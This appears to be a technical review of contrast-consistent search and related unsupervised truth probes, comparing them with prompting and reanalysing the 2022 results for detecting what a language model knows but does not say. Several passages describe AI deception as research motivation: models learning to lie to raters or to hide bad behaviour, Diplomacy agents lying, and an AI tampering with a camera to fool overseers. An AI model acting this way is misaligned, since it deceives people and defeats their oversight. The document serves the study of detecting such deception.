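# Unsupervised Truth Probes Compared with Prompting: Do They Reveal What a Language Model Will Not Say?

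## What is being compared, and what would count as the probe knowing more?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have marked true or false, but an unsupervised probe learns without any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and presented it as a first step towards discovering what a model knows as distinct from what it says. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) replied that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature of the text is most prominent, which may not be its truth.

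Prompting is the obvious baseline for a truth probe, since anyone who wants a yes or no from a language model can ask it. "Know" is shorthand here. Farquhar and colleagues use it for whatever in the model's weights causes consistently successful predictions, and they leave open whether a model has beliefs in the human sense.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

When a language model is given the question "Are cats mammals?", it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Prompting the model means comparing the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". A probe uses the activations themselves, often from a middle layer, instead of the model's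 answer.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation for the text $x$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a text lies. A probe this simple could hardly work out whether cats are mammals by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the model had already computed the answer. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe with thousands of weights can also learn a good deal from its training labels. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the usual check, which Hewitt and Liang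 devised. The same probe is also trained on randomised labels, and the model is credited only with the difference between the two accuracies.

To train a supervised probe, a researcher collects many statements, labels each one true or false, and adjusts the probe's weights until its scores agree with the labels. Burns and colleagues treat the accuracy of such a probe as a ceiling for unsupervised probes, which are trained without labels.

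An unsupervised probe starts from contrast pairs. The researcher writes each question out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and doing the same for "No", removes most of the difference due to the word alone. CCS then looks for a direction that gives the two halves of each pair confident and opposite truth values. A PCA probe takes the direction in which the differences between the halves vary most. Neither procedure determines which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to choose the sign afterwards.

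### How a wrong answer can sit on top of a right representation

Burns and colleagues trace the gap between a model's output and its knowledge to training. A model that learns to imitate human text will reproduce common misconceptions, even if representing truth internally is useful to it. If it learns to please human raters, it will produce whatever they approve, including errors they cannot detect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence for this second effect by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of training on ratings. After this training, the models asserted claims much more often, and the increase was largest where their measured internal belief in the claim was low.

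Context can mislead a model too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models example questions with wrong answers and decoded a prediction from each layer. In the early layers, the predictions resembled those that followed correct examples. Beyond a certain layer they diverged, and accuracy fell progressively. Halawi and colleagues traced part of this drop to components in the late layers that copy false information from the examples, and disabling those components reduced the drop. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can hold a better answer internally and lose it before the output, at least when the prompt supplies the false information.

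False answers can also come from a lack of knowledge. Burns and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can evaluate whether the input is true and does so while processing it. If the model doesn't do this, it contains no such evaluation for a probe to find.

Where there is something to find, a probe might avoid this problem entirely. CCS uses neither human labels nor the model's outputs, so the raters' mistakes do not enter its training. Burns and colleagues imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to the other players. Such agents might lie very well and still represent internally that they were lying. The 2022 experiments did not test this idea, because they included no model that actively deceived anybody.

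Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by using a predictor to search for plans whose camera footage will look good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond and doctors the camera looks as good as one that protects it, although the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict the footage. Suppose the designers add a "reporter" that answers questions about what is going on, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Two kinds of reporter would fit those cases equally well. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's own representation into an answer, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe. They give different answers only in the hard cases, where nobody can supply labels, and if the labellers ever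 make a mistake, training favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, whereas Burns and colleagues study the same problem through experiments on present models. Dropping the labels removes the incentive to copy the labellers' errors, but it does not guarantee a direct translator, because a model may represent what people believe as well as what is true.

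### The ladder of questioning

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the project page of a research group working on the problem, describes some variation on asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach. The variations matter a great deal. They form a rough ladder of effort:

| Rung | What the questioner does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asks the question alone and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | One query |
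| Calibrated zero-shot | Moves the threshold until the two answers come out equally often | A batch of questions with roughly balanced answers |
| Few-shot | Puts other questions, with answers, in front | Correct answers, or the model's own earlier predictions |
| Reworded questions | Asks in several phrasings and combines the results | A rule for choosing or combining |
| Reasoning first | Lets the model write at length before it answers | More computation |
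| Repeated sampling | Asks many times | More computation and a rule for picking one answer |
| Self-judgement | Shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct | A further query |

Many models favour one of the two answers whatever the question, and calibration corrects for this. It uses no labels, but it assumes that about half the answers should be "Yes".

Few-shot prompting is supervised if people supply the example answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also tests a bootstrapped version, in which the model labels the examples itself, then relabels them over several rounds with its previous answers in the prompt. This version is a natural comparison for an unsupervised probe because neither needs correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes another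 method that elicits labels without human supervision and without reading activations. Consistent with the argument about prominent features, this method did no better than guessing when the hidden criterion for a good poem was whether it mentioned the sun.

Wording alone has a large effect on a model's answers. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had BERT, an early language model, fill in blanks. It ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by" but Microsoft, the correct answer, first for "DirectX is created by". Across 41 kinds of fact, choosing a better phrasing raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining phrasings raised it to 39.6%. These gains involved supervision, because Jiang and colleagues used known facts to select and weight the phrasings. Their general point still holds that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what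 a model knows.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps more than one might expect on simple factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that were effectively unreachable with it off, although most of the questions needed no chain of inference. Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Another part came from the model recalling related facts, which then helped it reach the answer. Even a model trained to reason may not use its reasoning to recall facts as well as it could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge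 Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one percentage point on two question sets.

Gekhman and colleagues sample a model's answers repeatedly and count a question as reachable if any sample is correct. That standard is hard to meet by chance when the answer is a name, but two samples can cover every possible answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" For yes-or-no questions, the questioner therefore has to settle on one answer, for instance by majority vote.

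There is little reason to treat self-judgement, the top rung, as a report of what is happening inside the model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They found no evidence that a model's replies about its own knowledge tracked its internal probabilities better than a nearly identical model's replies would. Self-judgement may still help by giving the model a second attempt at the question.

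### Three claims about a probe

Discussions of truth probes conflate three claims of very different strength. The parity claim is that a probe is about as accurate as prompting. The better-than-this-prompt claim is that a probe is more accurate than some particular way of prompting. The main result for CCS is of this kind, an average lead of four percentage points over calibrated zero-shot prompting. The recovery claim is that a probe yields correct answers that no reasonable questioning of the same model would produce.

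Total accuracy cannot establish or rule out the recovery claim. If prompting and a probe each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may be right about the same 70, in which case the probe adds nothing, or about a rather different set. Even a less accurate probe could recover something that prompting missed.

"No reasonable questioning" also needs a definition. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as known if at least one wording elicits the correct answer with a probability above a set threshold. By that standard, recovery would mean that the probe identifies a fact that no wording elicits above the threshold. But when there are only two possible answers, enough rewording will produce the right one by chance. A fair test therefore fixes the questioning procedure in advance and accepts one final answer per question.

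Four conditions then have to hold before anyone should accept a case of recovery.

Someone must know the truth independently of both the model and the probe, which is difficult because the method is meant for questions that people cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues score every method against correct answers on held-out questions and acknowledge that nobody would have those answers in the real application. Experiments have to use questions the researcher can answer as stand-ins and keep the answers from the probe. Even with these questions, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth for what the model knows, as opposed to what people know.

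The probe must not have learned the task from labels, or its extra correct answers might come from the researcher's knowledge. Small amounts of supervision are easy to introduce by accident. Burns and colleagues chose the probe's sign, which determines which answers it counts as true, by taking whichever gave higher test accuracy. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign in a similar way, and chose the layer where CCS worked best on a standard mathematics set. These choices don't teach the probe individual answers, but they give it help that an auditor would not have on questions without known answers. A probe trained on labels from a different, easier task is an intermediate case.

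Questioning and probing must get comparable effort. If the probe has hundreds of unlabelled questions to learn from and several training runs to choose among, the questioner should have the same questions for calibration and bootstrapping, and some freedom to reword them. A claim about all reasonable questioning must also cover questioning that lets the model reason at length. The comparison by Canavan and colleagues is broad, but none of its methods lets the model reason before answering. A model that has written two thousand tokens may have computed things that were never in the activations the probe read, which is a fair objection if the aim is to compare the two methods using equal computation. But the recovery claim is about what questioning can bring out, so the extra computation counts as part of the questioning.

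The extra correct answers must also hold up on new data. In the example above, a probe that guessed at random would be right on about 15 of the 30 questions that prompting missed, so a list of such successes proves nothing. To show that the probe adds information, researchers would have to fix a rule in advance for when to believe it over prompting, and that rule would have to be right more often than wrong on new questions. The test should also include new wordings, because wording can change a probe's results. Noël built probes for whether a model registers that it is being evaluated, and varied only the text that framed the task. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on the framing. Those were not truth probes, but researchers build some truth probes the same way.

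A probe that met all four conditions would have found information, but not necessarily something like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe could pass every test above and still fail the use requirement, because the information it reads might not affect what the model goes on to do.

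### Why the strongest claim carries the safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case that relies on reading a model's internals does so because the model's answers may be untrustworthy. Burns and colleagues worry that a model that earns more reward by hiding its bad behaviour may learn to lie about it, and that training would then in effect optimise the model against the people who question it. Parity on ordinary questions doesn't address this worry, since the probe might fail on exactly the questions where the answers do. Beating one prompt may only mean that the auditor should write a better prompt. The safety case therefore needs the recovery claim to hold for the kind of falsehood the auditor is worried about.

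An auditor can detect some of a model's falsehoods by questioning it, without examining its internals. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying by checking whether a model's statements contradict a belief elicited by asking it questions. It accepts the belief only if the answers stay consistent across related questions.

A probe that only matches prompting may still be useful. Once trained, a linear probe takes very little compute to run and needs no generated text, so it could be used to monitor far more material than anyone would pay to check through lengthy prompting. If its errors differ from those of prompting, disagreements between the two can help identify cases that deserve a closer look. Farquhar and colleagues reject CCS as a detector of knowledge but accept that contrast pairs may remain useful for studying what models represent.

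## How does contrast-consistent search get answers without labels?

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a text besides its truth would take opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair, so they searched the language model's activations for a direction with this property. The search does not change the model's weights.

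### From questions to centred activations

The researcher first writes each question as a contrast pair. The two answers can be "Yes" and "No" or any other pair, as long as exactly one is right. For a film review, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." was positive or negative, and completed the text once with "positive" and once with "negative". They took up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, balanced them so that each answer was right equally often, and trained on 60% of them. Balancing makes a small use of labels, since it requires knowing the right answers.

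The model then reads both texts, and the researcher records the activation of the last token in each. The answer comes at the end, so by then the model has processed both the question and the answer. Some of the models have an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. When Burns and colleagues used the encoder's activations, they had to put the answer into the encoder along with the question, because otherwise the two texts in a pair would have produced identical activations.

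The final word of each text is a problem. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly confident and consistent, and would answer "Yes" to everything. This is why CCS subtracts the average of each group, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts.

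As a toy example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. With four questions, two of which have the correct answer "Yes", the average "Yes" activation is (5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for the true "Yes" texts and (0, −1) for the false ones. Subtracting the average "No" activation, (−5, 0), from the "No" texts gives the same two results, so the activations now differ only by whether the text is true.

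This depends on the balance between "Yes" and "No" among the right answers. If the right answer to all four questions were "Yes", the two averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would leave only zeros. With three "Yes" answers out of four, subtraction would preserve the signs of the truth values but distort their sizes, leaving 0.5 for each true "Yes" text and −1.5 for the false one.

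In real activations, subtracting each group's mean removes only the part of the answer word's effect that is the same for every question, so Farquhar and colleagues describe the word feature as partly removed. They also proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not only truth, can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. Burns and colleagues rescale each group after subtracting its mean, but found the rescaling less essential than the subtraction.

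### The loss, worked by hand

The probe gives each centred activation a score between 0 and 1, using the weights $\theta$, the constant $b$ and the squeezing function $\sigma$ introduced earlier. Write $p^+$ for the score of the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the score of the "No" text. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms for each question:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

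$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all the questions. The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence term is zero when at least one of the scores is 0.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The scores add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller score is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The table compares this pair with others. Its last column gives the averaged score that determines CCS's answer, which is "Yes" if the score is above 0.5.

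| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

Neither term would work alone. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would have a consistency loss of zero while distinguishing nothing. A probe that gave 0 to every text would have a confidence loss of zero and be equally useless. Together, the two terms rule out both solutions. If the probe gives the same score $k$ to every text, the total is

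$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1$$

which is smallest at $k = 0.4$, where it equals 0.20. No constant can do better, so a probe has to separate the halves of at least some pairs to get below 0.20.

That makes 0.20 a useful benchmark for new questions. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS and found that its loss on held-out questions was sometimes higher than 0.20. The probes had overfitted their training pairs and often rated both halves of a new pair true, or both false. They could still answer correctly. In the last row of the table, the scores 0.9 and 0.8 are badly inconsistent, but the answer is still "Yes" because the "Yes" text scores higher. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the scores behave like probabilities.

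Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term to exclude the constant 0.5, but it does more than that. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each term removed in turn. On five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%, confidence-only probes scored between 81% and 100%, and consistency-only probes between 60% and 70%. (The confidence-only probes did not collapse to a constant 0 because they had no constant $b$, without which a probe cannot score every centred activation low.) To prevent a constant 0.5, Schouten and Bloem then fixed the length of the weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero, and removed the directions in which the training activations did not vary at all, but the consistency-only probes still performed poorly.

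A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a score near 0.5, and two such scores add up to about 1 regardless of the texts' content. Consistency is therefore informative only along directions where the activations are spread out. The confidence term pushes the probe towards these directions, because extreme scores are easiest to produce there. This helps when truth is among the most strongly represented differences between the texts, but otherwise it can lead the probe away from truth.

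### Fitting the probe and reading an answer

There is no formula for the best CCS weights, so training starts from random ones and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. Different starting points can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Schouten and Bloem instead reported results over 30 starting points. All the probes reached about 99% accuracy on statements about which country a city is in, but accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. EleutherAI warns that CCS may need many trials to produce a good probe.

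Once training is done, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. They may disagree, since the loss only encourages consistency, so CCS averages them:

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

For the cat example, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is greater than $p^-$, which happens exactly when the "Yes" activation lies further along the probe's direction than the "No" activation. The constant $b$ can influence which weights training arrives at, but given the weights, it doesn't affect the answer because it shifts both halves equally.

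### Which side means "true"?

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the true half of every pair and 0.1 to the false half. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant swaps these two values. Both probes have a loss of 0.01 per pair, so the training does not favour the one that answers every question correctly over the one that answers every question wrongly.

When the two scores don't add up to 1, reversal does change the original loss slightly. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 costs 0.05, while its reversal, 0.1 and 0.8, costs only 0.02. The cause is a quirk that Farquhar and colleagues point out. The confidence term is low when a score is near 0 but gives no credit for a score near 1, so the loss favours lower scores in general. That preference has no connection with truth, and Farquhar and colleagues remove it by taking the smallest of four numbers:

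$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\}^2$$

With this version, reversing the probe leaves the loss exactly unchanged.

Burns and colleagues chose the probe's sign by its test accuracy. Roger notes that this extracts one bit of information from the test labels. It also means that no probe can score below 50%. The choice adds little to the score of a probe that guesses at random, which would average about 52% on 400 questions. It matters much more for a good probe, because one with 90% accuracy would have 10% accuracy with its sign reversed.

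Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the sign without labels, though only as something possible in principle. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides. If the probe is tracking truth, one statement is true and the other false, though we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. So the probe's "false" side is the one where it puts "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain". This only works if the model can evaluate compound statements and the probe works on them too.

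Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe a later software package, *CCS-Lib*, with a version of CCS that instead sets the sign through Platt scaling. This method multiplies a classifier's raw score by one learned number and adds another, so a negative multiplier reverses the probe. But Platt scaling ordinarily learns both numbers from labelled examples, and used that way it would also take the sign from labels.

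### Two simpler methods that use the same pairs

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that dispense with the CCS loss. Both begin by subtracting one half of each centred pair from the other:

$$c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$$

Anything the model represents the same way in both texts, such as the subject of the question, cancels out. What remains should mostly reflect which text is true. Both methods look for a direction $\theta$ in these differences and sort the questions by whether $\theta^\top c_i$ is above or below zero. They too need a sign choice at the end.

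The PCA probe finds its direction by principal component analysis, a standard technique with an exact solution, so it does not depend on a lucky start. It is less obvious why the greatest variation should have anything to do with truth. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023), the explanation, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose, comes from expanding the variance. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Centring has made both averages zero, so

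$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms measure confidence, since they are large when both halves lie far from zero. The last term, $-2E[XY]$, measures consistency, since it is large when the halves lie far from zero on opposite sides. A pair at +1 and −1 has a difference of 2, while a pair at +1 and +1 has a difference of 0 and adds nothing to the variance. Maximising the variance therefore favours much the same properties as minimising the CCS loss, which helps explain why the PCA probe comes close to CCS in accuracy.

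Emmons suggested that the small remaining gap might come from the constant $b$, which CCS has and the PCA probe lacks. But $b$ cannot affect the answer directly, because it cancels out in the algebra above. Once they have a direction $\theta$, both methods apply the same rule to $c_i$, and they differ only in how they find $\theta$.

The expansion also shows how the PCA probe can go wrong. If the two halves vary widely but independently, the confidence terms alone can make the variance large. Schouten and Bloem saw what looks like an example when they took activations from the full stop after the answer. For the statements about cities, the direction of greatest variance gave 51% accuracy, while the direction of second-greatest variance gave 97%. Their method, which has an exact solution, drops the confidence terms and finds the direction in which the halves vary most strongly in opposition.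 It reached 99% on the same data. The quantity it maximises is small in directions where the activations barely vary, so the method does not favour those directions, as the consistency term in CCS can on its own.

Bimodal salience search, the other method from 2022, looks for a direction in which the differences form two separate humps. Burns and colleagues had a specific worry about variance. A network could store a feature in large or small numbers and behave identically, provided later layers rescaled it to match, so the size of a spread says little about how much the feature matters. Their alternative minimises a ratio:

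$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \text{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i : \theta^\top c_i \geq 0\}}{\text{Var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

The numerator measures the spread of the differences on each side of zero, and the denominator measures their overall spread. The ratio is about 0.02 for four differences in two tight groups (−1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1) and 0.4 for four evenly spaced differences (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5). Multiplying all the values by ten changes neither ratio. As with CCS, the search has to start from random directions, and Burns and colleagues kept the best of 20 attempts.

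### What the model has to supply

Like CCS, the two simpler methods need a model that can evaluate the text and does so while reading it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when these conditions hold. For example, a model that could work out a sum if asked might not check "Is 22+59=237? Yes" when reading it.

The result of the evaluation also has to lie along a direction in the model's activations that separates true texts from false ones. Burns and colleagues express this condition by saying that a supervised probe trained with labels should reach high accuracy on the same activations. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers, but an auditor without such answers would have to assume it.

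CCS can fail where a supervised probe succeeds. Roger added distracting text after the answer, such as "That's right!", and applied CCS to the last layer of GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. CCS's accuracy fell sharply, but a supervised probe on the same layer was unaffected. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that such a model discards abstract information near its output unless that information helps predict the next token. This would explain why CCS did better at the earlier layer, but Roger acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the supervised probe still worked at the last one.

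## Did contrast-consistent search beat prompting in its first tests?

In the 2022 experiments of Burns and colleagues, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of the questions correctly, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. But most of this lead came from one model, and the prompting method was close to the simplest possible.

### The models, the questions and the scores

Burns and colleagues tested six language models that other groups had released by 2021. GPT-J writes text one token at a time, as today's chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, so they cannot write out an answer in the usual way. Burns and colleagues therefore trained these two further on labelled sentence pairs to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, and took the model's preference for "implies" over "contradicts" as its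 answer. This procedure is only loosely "prompting", and it also relies on human labels from another task. CCS used the activations of the same retrained models.

Of the ten datasets, two cover whether a review is positive or negative, two the topic of a text, two the relation between a pair of texts, and two the most plausible cause, effect or ending of a short story. The other two are a set of general yes-or-no questions and a test of physical common sense. Where a dataset had more than two possible answers, Burns and colleagues offered the right one and a wrong one picked at random. Most of these tasks require a model to judge a text it has just read, and few require a fact that it might know and not say.

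Burns and colleagues worded each question in about nine ways and tested every method on the 40% of questions held out from training. The table gives the accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and wordings, with the supervised probe included as a ceiling for comparison.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe | CCS minus calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
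| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | +4.0 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

### Where the four points come from

CCS is 8.4 points ahead of uncalibrated prompting. Calibration, which only moves a threshold, accounts for 4.4 of those points, slightly more than the 4.0 gained by switching from calibrated prompting to CCS.

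The remaining lead is very uneven across models. The five differences in the table add up to 20.1 points, and T5 accounts for 12.7 of them. Without T5, the average lead falls to about 1.9 points. DeBERTa's gain and RoBERTa's loss cancel out, so the whole average lead comes from the three models that can write an answer.

UnifiedQA is a version of T5 with further training on answering questions. Calibrated prompting is 21.6 points more accurate on UnifiedQA than on T5, while CCS is only 10.6 points more accurate, so CCS's lead over prompting shrinks from 12.7 points to 1.7. Most likely, T5 could often evaluate the answers but had not learned to respond to questions in this form. CCS did get something out of T5 that these prompts did not, though better prompts might have got it too. The UnifiedQA result suggests that the probe adds much less once a model has had some training in answering questions.

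GPT-J had the second-largest gain, but its accuracy was close to guessing under both methods. Near 50%, the sign choice matters because it keeps CCS from scoring below 50% on any dataset, while prompting can score lower. The averages don't show how much of the lead this explains, but *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* later showed that random probes also did well when given the same sign choice.

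Including T0 would cut CCS's average lead over prompting to about 1.2 points. Burns and colleagues left it out because its training had included nine of the ten datasets, and some of the test questions, which inflates its prompted accuracy. That is a fair reason if the aim is to compare the methods on unfamiliar tasks. (UnifiedQA's training had included one of the ten datasets, which they did not expect to matter.) But T0's results are still informative about CCS. A supervised probe on its activations reached 90.5%, and its prompted answers were equally accurate, yet CCS reached only 77.6%. Training one CCS probe on all ten datasets together raised this to 84.8%, still well below T0's prompted accuracy. For the other five models, pooling the datasets made almost no difference on average.

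Burns and colleagues report that the four-point lead is statistically significant at the 0.00001 level. They treat the 3,800 test questions as the sample, which gives a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The lead would therefore probably hold on new questions from the same datasets with the same five models, but this calculation doesn't tell us much about other models. If we treat the five models' differences as the sample, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and a true average difference of zero would not be very surprising.

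*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list, records an error in how the released code formatted inputs for GPT-J. It also notes that the code computed the averages for centring before separating training questions from test questions, so the test questions, but not their labels, influenced the centring. The list gives no estimate of how much either problem changed the published accuracies.

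### Two different parts of the model

For T5 and UnifiedQA, the probe used the last layer of the encoder, while the prompted answer came from the decoder. Burns and colleagues ran CCS separately on the last layer of each and kept whichever generally gave the lower loss, a choice that needs no labels.

The two methods also gave the model different input. In ordinary prompting, the encoder receives only the question, and the decoder then assigns a probability to each answer. When CCS uses the encoder, the encoder processes the question and a proposed answer together, so the probe can use information from processing "Are cats mammals? No" as one text, which the prompted model never does. A closer comparison would prompt the model with a question and a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is right. Burns and colleagues did not try this, so part of CCS's lead on T5 could come from the difference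 in input.

### Steadier across wordings

The accuracy of CCS varied less with the wording of the question than that of calibrated prompting. Its standard deviation across wordings averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting. The difference was largest for UnifiedQA, at 2.7 points against 7.1. This consistency may matter more than a few points of average accuracy to someone who has to rely on a single wording.

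The comparison gave CCS an advantage, though, because Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all the wordings of a dataset, while each prompted answer depended on only one. Prompting could also have used all nine wordings without any labels, by asking each question in every wording and taking the majority answer.

The spread also matters for CCS's four-point lead, because the table reports averages over good and bad wordings. If accuracy across nine wordings follows a bell curve, the best wording should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 76% for both calibrated prompting and CCS. This is a rough estimate, and finding the best wording takes labels, but it suggests that a questioner with a few labels could have made up the four points by choosing the wording well.

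CCS often did well when trained on only a few contrast pairs, and sometimes on just one, although results for individual datasets then varied a great deal. For this test, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt wording that gave the highest zero-shot accuracy, so this test, too, relied on labels.

### The misleading prefix

To test whether CCS still works when a model's output is false, Burns and colleagues tried to induce wrong answers. Before each question, they put a list of other questions with absurd answers, such as that Americans live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected a model trained to continue text to keep answering wrongly, even if it internally represented the correct answers.

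On UnifiedQA, the prefix cut the accuracy of calibrated prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. With the prefix, CCS was therefore almost 13 points more accurate. Of the 2022 experiments, this one comes closest to the case that matters for safety, in which a model will not say what it knows.

*My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* points out that the prefix did not greatly mislead the other five models. Prompting accuracy fell by 2.8 points on T5, 2.3 on T0 and 0.8 on DeBERTa, and rose on RoBERTa and GPT-J. CCS lost more than prompting on DeBERTa, falling by 3.1 points. Because the prefix had so little effect on these models, they provide little evidence about robustness.

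Even on UnifiedQA, the result depended on which activations the probe used. With activations from the decoder, the part that produces the answer, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy by 7.5 points, from 81.0% to 73.5%, compared with 9.5 points for prompting. Burns and colleagues conclude that layers further from the output are more robust and that CCS can take advantage of this. The supervised probe supports their conclusion. Its accuracy stayed at about 90% with and without the prefix, so the information was still present. The result also resembles the finding of Halawi and colleagues that most of the harm from false examples occurs in the late layers. But then the robustness is a property of the encoder's activations, and CCS has it only when it uses them.

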